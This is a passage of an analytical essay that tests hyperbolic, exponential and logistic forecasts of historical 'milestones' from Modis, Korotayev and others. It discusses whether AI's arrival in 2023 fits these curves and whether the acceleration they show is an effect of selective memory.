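Korotayev's formula implies a schedule of future milestones, though he does not publish one and does not expect the formula to hold. The wait after a milestone in year t is (2029 − t)/2.054 years. After a milestone in 1995, the wait is 34/2.054, or 16.6 years, which puts the next one in late 2011 or early 2012. The table's two hyperbolic columns repeat this calculation, one starting from 1995 with this formula and the other from 1991 with his fit to Panov's list.

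| Next milestones | Modis's exponential, from 1995 | Korotayev's fit to Modis's list | Korotayev's fit to Panov's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2012 | 2010 |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2026–27 | 2025 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Accumulation date | 2020–21 | 2029 | 2027 |

Korotayev's fit to Modis's list therefore predicts about four milestones between 1995 and the end of 2026, each comparable to nuclear energy or the Internet. Modis's logistic curve predicts none before 2033, although the two curves fit the past about equally well.

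### How much an R² of 0.999 proves

Modis had warned against R² in his 2006 review because Kurzweil had printed it on his exponential fits as if it showed how good they were. Modis drew steeply rising points and an almost horizontal line, and noted that the correlation between them was still perfect. Correlation measures only whether two sets of values rise together, not how close they are. He recommended adding up the squared differences between the data and the fitted curve or, better, using chi-square.

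The range of the data is another problem, which Modis did not raise. The intervals run from six billion years down to 45 years, about eight powers of ten, and R² measures the formula's misses against that entire range. Recalculating from the published dates reproduces Korotayev's R² of 0.9989, but his formula typically misses an interval by about 21 per cent. At worst, it predicts 108 million years between the first mammals and the first flowering plants, when the published dates give 71 million.

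Even random intervals between milestones would fit a straight line well. If each interval were a random share, from 10 to 90 per cent, of the time left before the singularity, the line would still have an R² of about 0.99 over eight powers of ten.

R² also barely changes with the singularity date. A few extra decades make no difference to an event a billion years ago, so only the last few milestones affect the date. If the singularity is fixed at 2045 and the line refitted, R² is still 0.9989. If it is fixed at 2100, R² is 0.998, but the next milestone moves from 2012 to about 2038, close to the logistic's date. The 2100 curve fits recent history poorly, giving 82 years for the interval after 1900, which lasted 50. The difference is clearer in the sum of squared errors, which is about 40 per cent larger than for 2029. If the errors are independent and random, a rough 95 per cent range for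 the singularity date runs from the early 2000s to about 2070.

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, runs into a related problem when he applies his method to the early universe, counting time forwards from the Big Bang. The fit has an R² of 0.999996, which he concedes "seems too good". Each phase of the early universe lasted far longer than everything before it, so its length nearly equals the age of the universe when it ended. A rate defined as one divided by the length must then closely follow one divided by the age, whatever the data. He makes this concession only for the cosmic series, but the same problem affects the milestones on Earth to a lesser degree. As on Kurzweil's charts, every interval is a sizeable share of the time left, so no point can be far from the line.

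### What might happen at the finite date

If the formula held, milestones would arrive every few months and then every few hours as 2029 approached. In *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, Nazaretyan takes the extrapolation seriously and expects a "polyfurcation", a split between very different possible futures, near the middle of the century. Korotayev objects that the calculations Nazaretyan relies on do not give that date; the most rigorous of them, Panov's, gave 2004.

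Kurzweil, whose charts started much of this discussion, does not use them to date the singularity. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blogger asked why the line on the chart did not put the singularity in the present instead of 40 years away. Kurzweil replied that it is not valid to extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. He is right about his own chart, which counts time back from the present and so cannot show the future. But the same data do imply a date if the zero point can move, as in Korotayev's fit. Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) adds that his singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity.

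Another view is that the infinity only marks where the formula stops being usable. Bellina and colleagues argue that real systems change in discrete steps, and that their model never reaches infinity at a finite date when computed in steps. That is true if the steps are equal periods of time. Even then, with yearly steps and their fitted values, a rate of two milestones a year grows to ten million a year within five years. Their forecast of future milestones, however, steps from one milestone to the next. Each step multiplies the rate by 1.513, so the intervals again shrink by a constant ratio and add up to a finite total. With the starting date corrected, their next milestones fall in about 2025 and 2044, and the accumulation date is about 2083.

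Korotayev treats the finite date as a sign that acceleration is about to end and change will slow. His precedent is world population, which followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then left it, decades before the formula would have reached infinity. He believes the pace of milestones has already begun to fall in the same way. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, also thinks the trend is close to its last step. His example is fundamental physics, where discoveries came fastest in the early to middle twentieth century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics, and have slowed since. Panov wrote in 2005 that humanity lives near the end of a four-billion-year cycle, though he warned against using his formula for serious predictions of the far future.

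The milestones show no sign of the slowdown. Korotayev's formula predicts 38 years for the interval that began in 1950. The actual interval was 45 years, but that error is smaller than his typical one. The previous interval was shorter than the formula predicts. Bellina and colleagues point out that nothing in a hyperbola would make it turn, since their models leave out external limits, such as scarce resources, that would cause a slowdown. LePoire suggests that a world without oil might have left the trend earlier. If so, the timing of a turning point depends on resources and can't be predicted from the curve alone.

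Korotayev argues that milestones are linked to population. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the intervals between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. The rate of milestones would then be proportional to population, perhaps because more people means more inventors. Bellina and colleagues call it a mistake to treat the two hyperbolas as one process, because population itself follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones only the rate does. Korotayev's derivation allows for that difference, but it cannot explain why milestones accelerated before humans existed.

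Even if the link is real, it does not imply that change will slow soon. If the rate is proportional to population, growth from 2.5 billion people in 1950 to about 8 billion today should have cut the 45-year interval to about 14 years. If the population levelled off, the intervals would stay at that length. They would lengthen only once the population fell, and LePoire cites a projection that it will peak around 2100.

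The runaway reading also has a problem, the Fermi paradox, which Panov discusses in a later chapter, *Singularity of Evolution and Post-singular Development in the Big History Perspective*. If intelligent life were common and its technology normally advanced as fast as on Earth, the galaxy should be full of visible civilisations, but astronomers see none. This counts against a runaway only if intelligent life is common, and nobody knows whether it is.

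### Does theory favour an S-curve?

A logistic curve plotted against milestone number starts out as an exponential, so the two follow the same hyperbola at first when plotted against calendar time. The S-shape shows only near the logistic's midpoint, where the intervals between milestones stop shrinking. Modis says that his data depart from a pure exponential only after the fall of Rome, and infers that dropping every milestone before humans appeared would hardly change the fit. This late departure also means that the evidence for an S-curve comes from the last handful of intervals, so his case needs support from theory.

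Modis argues that every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic. This is hard to dispute as an argument against infinite growth, but it doesn't give a date for the midpoint. In 2006 he tried a second way of finding the midpoint and got a different result. He assumed, as Kurzweil claimed, that the world was at the knee of the curve, and applied his own hundredfold limit on growth after the knee. That put the midpoint at milestone 32, around 2020, after a burst in which milestones arrived every six months, whereas his fitted logistic had the slowdown starting immediately. He called the two estimates "in good agreement considering the crudeness of the methods", although one gave 13 years to the next milestone and the other 38.

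A common reply to Modis is that a new S-curve can start where the old one levels off. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, accepts this but says that periods of slow growth between the curves will prevent runaway growth. The milestones are weak evidence for this because, by his own account, each was a burst of change followed by a lull, and the lulls shrank from billions of years to decades without stopping the acceleration.

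Twenty years after his first study, Modis added an argument from physics, based on entropy, a measure of disorder that can only increase in a closed system. He defines entropy, S, as the information content of a system, and complexity, C, as its capacity to take in information at a given time. Complexity is then the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt

Modis's example is a cup of coffee with cream on top. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the two liquids lie in separate layers, and at the end, when they have mixed completely. In between, the swirls make it hard to describe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll and a colleague modelled this process and found that complexity rose and then fell while entropy rose towards its maximum. Modis argues that the universe as a whole and the human world follow the same course, and that complexity is now at its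 peak.

Modis acknowledges that the milestones, unlike the coffee cup, do not belong to a closed system. Sunlight supplies the Earth with energy, and the Earth radiates heat into space, so entropy on Earth does not have to approach a ceiling while the Sun shines. He cites a result that the rate of change of entropy governs such open systems, but that does not mean the rate must rise and fall in a bell shape. The universe as a whole may count as closed, but nothing in its approach to maximum entropy suggests a midpoint in 1990. It will reach that state only after black holes have evaporated, which should take something like 10⁶⁷ years for one as heavy as the Sun.

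The milestone values also change meaning between the two papers. In the 2002 paper, the values were increases in complexity, so their sum was total complexity, which would keep rising towards a ceiling in ever-smaller steps. In the entropy paper, Modis treats the same values as complexity itself and their sum as something close to entropy, so complexity now falls, and the data cannot support both forecasts.

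Modis's new definition also undermines the S-curve. If complexity is the rate at which entropy grows, then the entropy gained during an interval is the complexity multiplied by the interval's length. Modis adds up the complexity values without doing this multiplication. He originally calculated each value by dividing a constant by the interval's length, so multiplying by the length gives the same constant every time. Entropy would therefore rise by the same amount at every milestone, so its graph would be a straight line, without the midpoint and ceiling of an S-curve.

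## Did the predicted milestones arrive, and does AI count as one?

Modis counts one great milestone since the Internet, artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023. None of the three forecasts had a milestone in that year. Counting from 1995, the exponential put the first one in 2009, Korotayev's hyperbola around the start of 2012, and Modis's S-curve in 2033. Modis has done most of the later checking of these forecasts, including his own.

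### Modis's verdicts from 2012 to 2026

Modis first assessed the forecast in 2012, three years after the exponential trend's first milestone was due. He saw a steady stream of significant discoveries but no obvious candidate for a milestone. In a January 2020 update, he wrote that the trend had predicted milestones for 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. (His other papers give 2009 instead of 2008 for essentially the same forecast.) His entropy paper, first published in 2022, raised the number of missing milestones to five. Modis acknowledged "many small ones" but saw nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

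Modis changed the count three years later. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) ranks the emergence of AI in 2023 with the Internet, the transistor, nuclear energy and the printing press. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, May 2026) keeps the date and the ranking. The table compares his counts with the number of milestones each schedule required by then.

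| Time of count | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve | Modis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2020 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | all | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | all | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2026 | all | 4 | 0 | 1 (as of May) |

The 2022 verdict refers to five milestones only because Modis's table of forecasts stops there. The exponential schedule predicted that all remaining milestones in history, an unlimited number, would arrive by about 2021. No recount of recent events could find that many, so this schedule failed outright.

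Modis took the same lack of milestones as support for his S-curve, writing in 2022 that the logistic pattern "so far seems to hold". The support is weaker than he suggests. The gap counts against a speed-up but doesn't show that a slowdown had begun, because a steady pace of one milestone every 45 years would also have left those twenty-five years empty.

### What a milestone in 2023 does to the curves

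If AI counts as a milestone, it arrived 28 years after the Internet. The exponential predicted a gap of 13.4 years, the hyperbola about 17 and the S-curve 38, so the two accelerating curves were too early and the S-curve was too late. The S-curve's error is clearly the smallest as a ratio, but in years it is close to the hyperbola's, at ten years compared with eleven.

A single late milestone would not have ruled out the exponential, which had already missed some older intervals by more than a factor of two. The miss is unusual for the hyperbola, because the actual interval is 1.7 times the predicted one and the formula's largest error on the older milestones is a factor of about 1.5.

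The 28-year interval is a more serious problem for the S-curve than a ten-year forecasting error, because the shortest interval the curve allowed at any point in history was just under 38 years. Modis accounts for the shorter interval by raising the amount of complexity he attributes to the Internet. His formula assigns more complexity to a milestone when the next one arrives sooner, so AI's early arrival makes the Internet more important even though nobody has measured anything new about the Internet.

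The interval between milestones also shrank. On the dates that Modis uses in 2026, the last five intervals are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. He correctly points out that the shrinking has slowed recently. The latest interval is 61 per cent as long as the one before, while the exponential requires 47 per cent. But the S-curve, unlike the exponential, predicts that intervals will start to lengthen, and the latest interval is the shortest on the list.

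### Fourteen milestones and a refitted peak

For the 2025 study's new dataset, Modis dropped everything before the domestication of fire, which he dates to 700,000 years ago, because the older milestones hardly affect the shape of the curve near its peak. He kept three of the thirteen lists from 2002: Sagan's, Boyer's and his own, which he now credits jointly to himself and Eric Schwartz, a professor of cognitive and neural systems at Boston University. He then added 25 milestones produced by ChatGPT, which he checked and edited.

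He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. According to the paper, two of them, the biochemist John Walker and the physician Peter Ratcliffe, each suggested one or two events to add, as did a former research director at CERN and a chemical engineer.

Modis grouped all 128 entries into 14 canonical milestones, as before. He repeated the analysis with only the 56 "major" entries, meaning events that appear at least twice in the dataset, and got a similar curve.

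| | S-curve of 2002 | S-curve of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | about 1990 | about 2015 |
| Shortest interval allowed | 38 years | 26 years |
| First milestone after the Internet | 2033 | 2023, now part of the data |
| Second | 2078 | 2050–52 |
| Third | 2146 | 2085–92 |

Modis calls the new results largely compatible with the old. The bell curve is about as wide as before, and the Internet is still near the top. But the dates have changed a lot. The second milestone after the Internet has moved forward by more than 25 years, and the peak has moved back by about 25 years.

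The new peak falls at milestone 13.7 of 14, just before the end of the list, like the 2002 peak and the one in Coren's list. This time the peak also moved when Modis added an event, as we would expect if its position depends on where the list stops. A real peak around 2015 could produce the same result, but the 2002 fit pointed just as clearly to 1990.

The fit has three constants and rests on very little data. Modis says that the six milestones from the Renaissance onwards largely determine it, and they supply only five intervals because the one after AI is still running. In the 2025 paper, he reports an R² of about 0.98 and, to answer his own earlier objection to that statistic, also checks that the fitted values match the data in size. He does not fit an exponential there for comparison.

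For a rough comparison, the dates for the full list give five intervals of 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. An exponential fitted to these typically misses by about 20 per cent, while Modis's bell curve, which has one more adjustable constant, misses by about 13 per cent. With so few points, that difference could easily be chance, so the data don't yet show whether the pace is rising or falling. The exponential puts the next milestone at around 2036 instead of 2050.

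Modis's two versions lead to different conclusions about whether the pace of milestones has started to slow. The interval that just ended lasted 28 years. The full list gives 29 years from AI to the next milestone, which would be a slight slowdown, and the major entries give about 27, which would be a slight acceleration.

In 2026 Modis describes the method more modestly, as a "heuristic indicator rather than a precise quantitative measure". He also defends the assumption that all milestones are equally important, arguing that he selected each one because it reshaped human development, so they should be broadly comparable even if they differ in scale. That is a reasonable argument for listing both AI and the printing press as milestones, but it can't support his forecast that AI will add more complexity than the Internet, because he calculates AI's contribution entirely from the predicted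 date of the next milestone. If that milestone came in 2036, the calculated contribution would double without any change in AI.

### Who voted for AI?

The original method treated an event's presence on other people's lists as a vote. By that standard, AI has little support. Sagan and Boyer drew up their lists long before 2023, and Modis's own list also dates from the original study, unless he has since extended it. That leaves ChatGPT's list, which adds no independent judgement, because a language model trained on recent text will reflect how much people have been writing about AI, and because ChatGPT's own success is the reason for choosing 2023.

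The scientists add a little more evidence. Modis says that they saw the list of milestones and "tacitly approved" it while suggesting additions. The 2026 paper describes this as world-renowned scientists corroborating the inputs. But not objecting to an item on someone else's list is weaker evidence than naming it unprompted, and the views of the scientists who never answered the email are unknown.

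None of this shows that AI is unimportant, and many people would independently put it on such a list. But Modis decided to count it after the schedules had been published, when he knew how counting it or leaving it out would affect how accurate they looked.

Modis has also changed what the milestone consists of. In 2022, he suggested that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars. By 2025, he had given AI its own milestone in 2023, apart from big data and social media, and moved bioengineering and nanotechnology to the next one, around 2050. He describes AI as having arrived ten years early. But if the 2022 cluster is still the milestone, it hasn't arrived, and the 2033 forecast is still open.

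A forecast that gives a date without describing the event is easy to satisfy. For 2078, Modis suggested teleportation or the creation of life. He also noted that Boyer's list had ended with two undated future milestones, human devastation of species and the environment followed by the disappearance of humans, and that some scientists might prefer those for 2033 and 2078. Either a Mars landing or an ecological collapse would therefore have fulfilled the same forecast.

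Dating the AI milestone to 2023 is also a choice. Modis's stated rule is to use the year when society began to feel a milestone's impact significantly, not the year of the discovery. That rule fits AI, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and reached the general public over the following months. It does not fit the milestone of about 1950, which includes the transistor, invented in 1947, and the description of DNA's structure in 1953. Neither had changed many lives by then. If Modis also dated AI by its technical breakthrough, a natural choice would be 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning.

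That choice would reverse the result. An AI milestone in 2012 comes 17 years after the Internet, exactly as the hyperbola predicted and 21 years earlier than the S-curve predicted. If the milestone falls in 2022, the two forecasts miss by about the same number of years. Which curve fits better therefore depends on whether AI arrived when researchers found that it worked or when the public started using it.

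### How labels can rescue a schedule

Dividing recent history into more milestones favors the accelerating curves even more. For each date when those curves predicted a milestone, the next table lists developments that a generous reader might count as one.

| Due | Schedule | A label that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Exponential | Smartphones |
| 2012 | Hyperbola | Deep learning |
| 2015 | Exponential | CRISPR gene editing |
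| 2018 | Exponential | Language models built on the transformer, a new neural-network design |
| 2020 | Both | mRNA vaccines |
| 2021 | Exponential | AlphaFold's public database of predicted protein structures |
| 2024 | Hyperbola | Generative AI |

Each label is defensible. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines in December 2020, during a pandemic, and the technique may prove useful against other diseases. The hyperbola fits particularly well, with deep learning, mRNA vaccines and generative AI all within about a year of its dates. Someone who saw only this table might conclude that the milestones were arriving on time.

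The same method also produces matches for schedules that nobody believes in, such as one milestone every five years. Social media could count as the milestone for 2005, smartphones for 2010, CRISPR for 2015, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and AI agents for 2025. A scorer who can choose from dozens of notable developments will find one close to almost any date, so a match is very weak evidence for the curve.

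If mRNA vaccines count as a separate milestone, then penicillin, the polio vaccine, the contraceptive pill, the Moon landing and the personal computer would also have a claim. The 45 years between the cluster around 1950 and the Internet would then break into intervals of about a decade. But the accelerating schedules come from curves fitted to that 45-year interval. Filling those schedules with smaller events after 1995, while keeping the large clusters before it, creates an acceleration by changing what counts as a milestone.

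Modis's milestones are broad clusters of events. The one for the start of the twentieth century includes electricity, radio, the telephone, television, the car, the aeroplane, Einstein, the First World War and globalisation. At that level of detail, deep learning, mRNA vaccines and generative AI would probably count as one milestone. Their average date is about 2018, 23 years after the Internet. That is closer to the date from the hyperbola than to the one from the S-curve, but far from both.

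These are the results of the different choices:

| Counting decision | Interval after the Internet | Nearest schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No milestone yet | more than 31 years, still running | S-curve |
| AI, dated to its public impact in 2023 | 28 years | S-curve, narrowly |
| One cluster of recent advances, around 2018 | 23 years | Hyperbola |
| AI, dated to deep learning in 2012 | 17 years | Hyperbola |
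| Deep learning, mRNA vaccines and generative AI separately | 17, 8 and 3 years | Hyperbola |

The exponential does not win on any row, since labels can fill its first five dates but not the endless run that follows.

### Are great milestones recognised only later?

A defender of the accelerating schedule can also argue that the missing milestones have happened but nobody has recognized them yet. An event's importance depends partly on its consequences, which take time to appear. On this view, 2026 is too early to count the milestones of the 2010s.

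Modis thinks it unlikely that a milestone has gone unrecognized. He argues that people recognized most milestones immediately, including the Internet and AI, and understood the importance of nuclear energy well before it existed. He used the same argument in 2012, when he doubted that a milestone had come in 2009 because there was no obvious candidate.

His examples are good, but they come from a list of events people have already recognised. That list couldn't include milestones whose importance was still hidden, so it can't show how common they are. It also has at least one awkward case. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, the *New York Times* gave it a few paragraphs in a column of radio news.

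His dating rule also makes prompt recognition almost automatic, because it dates a milestone to the year when society began to feel its impact, which is about when people notice it. For example, people recognized AI at once if it is dated to 2023, but most took about a decade to notice it if it is dated to 2012, the year of the deep-learning breakthrough. Modis was among them, and wrote in 2012 that he saw no obvious candidate.

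Social media is another case from his own work. In the 2012 chapter, he recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He declined to count it, asking whether Thomas Edison would have agreed or whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. In 2025, he included social media with AI and big data in his fourteenth milestone, though perhaps only as a minor part of the cluster.

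A better test would compare lists that people made at different times. The lists in the 2002 study are of little use for this, because most end before the twentieth century and Sagan's calendar is too coarse to separate the transistor from the telescope. Their lack of entries for 1950 therefore doesn't show that the people who made them failed to notice what happened then.

How much late recognition could help depends on how many milestones are missing. The exponential requires an unlimited number of hidden events on the scale of the Internet, all before about 2021, and Modis's reply is more than enough to rule that out. The hyperbola requires four by the end of 2026. If AI is one of them, three are missing, and historians could conceivably one day find something in the biology of the 2010s that contemporaries undervalued. That possibility keeps the hyperbola from being refuted, but it isn't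 evidence for the hyperbola until somebody names the events and explains why they rank with nuclear energy.

### Who still defends the accelerating schedule?

No one seems to have defended the exponential schedule. Modis, an opponent of the singularity, calculated it to show where the trend would lead. He attributes the trend to "supporters of the singularity hypothesis", but Kurzweil did not use the milestones to arrive at his forecast of 2045. The schedule's failure therefore does not affect that date, though it removes one of the trends he offered as support.

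The general case for a singularity can also be made without the milestones. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 book that includes Modis's chapter, Eden, Moor and colleagues describe an "Argument from Acceleration": technological progress has long been speeding up, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. They trace the argument to trends in computing and economic data, which need to be tested separately.

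The hyperbola has more supporters, mostly in Big History, a field that treats the history of the cosmos, life and humanity as a single story. *The Singularity in Big History* presents today's rapid change as a possible continuation of a very long trend. Slides by Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, still show the constants of his 2018 fit, although the formula had predicted two milestones after the Internet by then. Most of these writers, including LePoire, accept the curve as a description of the past but don't expect its future dates to hold.

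In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2027–2029 at close to one. They give this estimate because those dates "surprisingly coincide" with the date of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which humanity's development could take different paths, and on the favourable path people and AI would work in symbiosis.

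The milestones fix the singularity date only to within several decades, so most forecasts of AGI would agree with it, which makes the coincidence less surprising than it sounds. The formula also describes only how often milestones occur, not what they are, so even a perfect hyperbola could not make AGI, rather than some other event, nearly certain. The predicted window had not opened by late 2026, so the forecast of AGI remains untested. Supporting it would require evidence about AI.

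Defenders of acceleration could make their best case by giving up the old dates. They could accept AI in 2023 as the first milestone after the Internet and admit that the hyperbola placed it eleven years too early. They could also point out that the interval between milestones still shrank from about 45 years to 28, below the S-curve's minimum of 38. If they then refit the hyperbola with AI added to Modis's original dates, the singularity moves from 2029 to roughly the early 2040s, and the next milestone falls at around 2033.

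This version fits the record about as well as Modis's refitted S-curve does, and it has the same weakness, since both match AI's arrival only because they were fitted after it. The hyperbola predicts a milestone in the early 2030s, while the refitted S-curve predicts none until about 2050. However, in 2022 Modis also gave 2033 as the date for his cluster of AI, robotics and bioengineering. If something large happens that year, supporters of the hyperbola could count it as the second milestone since the Internet, and supporters of the original S-curve could count it as the first.

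## Could the acceleration be an effect of how history is remembered?

Supporters of the hyperbola and the S-curve disagree about what comes next, but both accept that great events came faster and faster until the late twentieth century. According to the selective-memory argument, lists of milestones may not be evidence of this acceleration, because the shrinking intervals come from the way people write the lists.

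According to this argument, people know more about recent events than about old ones, partly because records and objects decay. Anyone who lists the great events of the past will therefore divide recent history more finely than older history. The intervals on the list will shrink towards the present even if equally important events happened at a constant rate.

Modis's canonical milestones divide history unevenly. In the version he printed in 2012, a single milestone covers the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the move of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, events that span some 240 million years in Sagan's calendar. Nuclear energy and the Internet, only 45 years apart, are separate milestones.

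### A steady history that seems to speed up

Suppose one notable event happens every year, with no acceleration, and the chance of an event making the list is one divided by its age in years. An event from ten years ago would have a one-in-ten chance, and one from a thousand years ago a one-in-a-thousand chance.

| Years before the list | Events that happened | Expected entries | Average gap in years |
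|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 2.3 | 39 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 2.3 | 390 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 2.3 | 3,900 |

Each row has ten times as many events as the one before, but each event is a tenth as likely to make the list. Every tenfold span of the past therefore gets the same number of entries (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10), and the gaps between entries grow in proportion to their age.

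The rule also gives the waiting time between entries. After any entry, the next one is equally likely to fall anywhere between that entry and the day the list was written, so on average it comes halfway. An entry 1,000 years old has a successor 500 years later on average, and an entry 100 years old has one 50 years later. One divided by the average wait is then

rate = 2 / (year of the list − t)

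where t is the year of the entry. Korotayev's fit to Modis's milestones was 2.054/(2029 − t). The two formulas are nearly identical, except that the date at which the rate goes to infinity is now the list-maker's own present.

Modis's list also has about the right number of entries. From 100 years to 10 billion years before 2000, each tenfold span of time contains two to four canonical milestones.

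The milestones are, however, spaced too regularly for random forgetting to explain. If chance alone decided which events were remembered, the wait for the next milestone would be between 35 and 75 per cent of the entry's age in about 11 of Modis's 27 cases, but it falls in that range in 26. His time bins, which widen towards the past, would have produced some of this regularity. A list-maker who deliberately gave each era its share would also produce it, as would a real law of acceleration.

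### Three versions of the doubt

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber builds a list of historical events that come at an accelerating pace, then gives reasons to distrust it. He counts back from an end date of 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture starts at 128, writing at 64, and the Industrial Revolution at 4. The first commercial computers and spacecraft come one lifetime before, and the personal computer and the Web half a lifetime before. Each distance from 2040 is the previous one halved one or more times, and he allows each date an error of a little over 10 per cent. He lists no event for the next date, 2020, a quarter of a lifetime before the end.

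He tells readers to treat the list with caution. He was born in 1963 and should not expect to live long past 2040, but he would like to witness the end point, so he may have picked out patterns that suit him. He adds that the historians Kurzweil cites are all contemporaries and may share a bias.

To show how the bias could work, he imagines a historian in 1525. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they converge on 1540. The exact halving depends on a convenient date for printing. With the more usual date of about 1450, the same method gives roughly 1554. Either date would have seemed near in 1525, and the three events are a reasonable choice.

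Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever-longer stretches of the past. Under this rule, which the worked example uses, the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets as much space as the period from four to eight. Under a second rule he suggests, the space for everything older than n years shrinks as 1/n. This favors recent history much more strongly. Each tenfold span would get only a tenth as many entries as the next, more recent one, which does not match Modis's evenly filled list. Schmidhuber offers both rules as conjectures and does not test either against data, such as page counts in history books. Schmidhuber (2012) updated the paper and left the question open.

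Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is often cited for the same argument, but his is about charts. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog, The Technium, which he reposted twenty years later, he points out that a chart with two logarithmic axes that counts time back from the present always seems to reach its singularity now. He imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then. People in 3006, he writes, will still see one approaching. Kelly does accept that the charts correctly trace exponential growth back to the beginning of the cosmos.

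His argument works for an exponential, which looks the same from every point along it, but not for a hyperbola, whose end date is the same no matter who draws the chart. Suppose Franklin had Modis's list with everything after the Industrial Revolution removed. The last completed interval would be the 316 years from the Renaissance to 1777. If each later interval were half as long as the one before, they would add up to another 316 years and end in 2093, not around 1800. For his chart to reach infinity in his own time, Franklin would need a different list, with more events from the eighteenth century. He might well have written one, but then the date would have moved because of his memory and judgement, not because of the shape of the chart.

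In a 2012 chapter, Modis questioned his own data, raising the possibility that "there may be no acceleration at all" and that the crowding of milestones is only a matter of perception. He wrote that the further back people look, the fewer events stand out in society's collective memory, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". In that case, the pattern would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year. In 2025 he recalled that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage.

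If Modis was right, the memory effect undermines his S-curve as much as Kurzweil's singularity, because both rest on the same intervals. It may also explain why the curve's midpoint keeps falling just before the end of the list. List-makers hesitate to include very recent events, so the intervals stop shrinking in the last few decades before each list is written. That would also explain why the peak moved between his two studies by roughly the number of years between them.

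### How far the replies work

When Modis reprinted the passage in 2025, he acknowledged that it had some truth but gave two reasons for keeping his results. His 2002 finding that lists by different people agreed is another possible reply.

He argues that the most important milestones, such as fire and agriculture, are never forgotten. For the distant past, there is a stronger argument for his case. If milestones had arrived every 45 years since life began four billion years ago, there would have been nearly 90 million of them, each as important as nuclear energy. No plausible amount of forgetting could hide that many, so it is very hard to believe that there has been no acceleration at all over the whole history of life.

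The reply is weaker against the objection that history is divided unevenly, since someone can remember every event and still merge the older ones into single milestones. Modis's list counts printing and the European discovery of America as one milestone, while Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 counts them separately. Modis also defended listing only events on the path leading to people, writing in 2002 that "the human point of view is all that counts". That choice is reasonable, but it favours events close to us in descent as well as in time.

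His other reason is that the forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that few great events could have been forgotten in so short a time. But the memory rule depends on the ratio between ages, not on the window's length in years. Seen from 2000, the Renaissance was about a hundred times as old as the Internet. A rule that gives each tenfold span equal space would distort this window just as much as a window from 50 million to five billion years ago.

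A steady pace is also much easier to believe over this period. One milestone every 45 years since the Renaissance would make about twelve, against the five Modis had in 2002. A historian could fill the gaps fairly easily with the Reformation, the telescope, Newton's physics, vaccination, the railway and telegraph, the germ theory of disease, and antibiotics. Some readers will think these too small to rank with nuclear energy, but they might have judged them differently in 1700 or 1880. So the memory argument is strongest over the last five hundred years, the part that determines the forecast dates, and weakest over billions of years.

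The agreement between independent lists shows that no single author invented the pattern. Kurzweil's charts add little evidence because, as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of long-term technology forecasts, notes, they reuse Modis's data. Panov's Russian list is better evidence. But even fully independent authors can be looking back from around the same date. The books and articles behind Modis's 2002 lists date from the last quarter of the twentieth century, and Panov published in 2005. If everyone remembers the recent past best, lists written within thirty years of each other should all show history speeding up towards about 2000.

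Kurzweil's claim about computing rests on recorded prices and speeds. Those measurements may have other problems, but memory cannot create a trend in them, as it could in the milestone charts.

### Do older lists point to their own time?

If the acceleration is real, a list written in 1900 and one written in 2000 should give roughly the same end date, but if it is an effect of memory, each list should give a date close to when it was written. Cutting off a modern list at an earlier year, as in the Franklin example, doesn't test this, because a modern author still chose the events.

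One early case is "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay by the American historian Henry Adams, dated 1 January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams borrowed the idea of phases from physical chemistry, where a substance changes abruptly from ice to water to steam, and applied it to human thought. He assumed a "law of squares", under which each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length.

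| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

The last phase is named after the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Adams wrote that in 1921 thought would come "to the limit of its possibilities".

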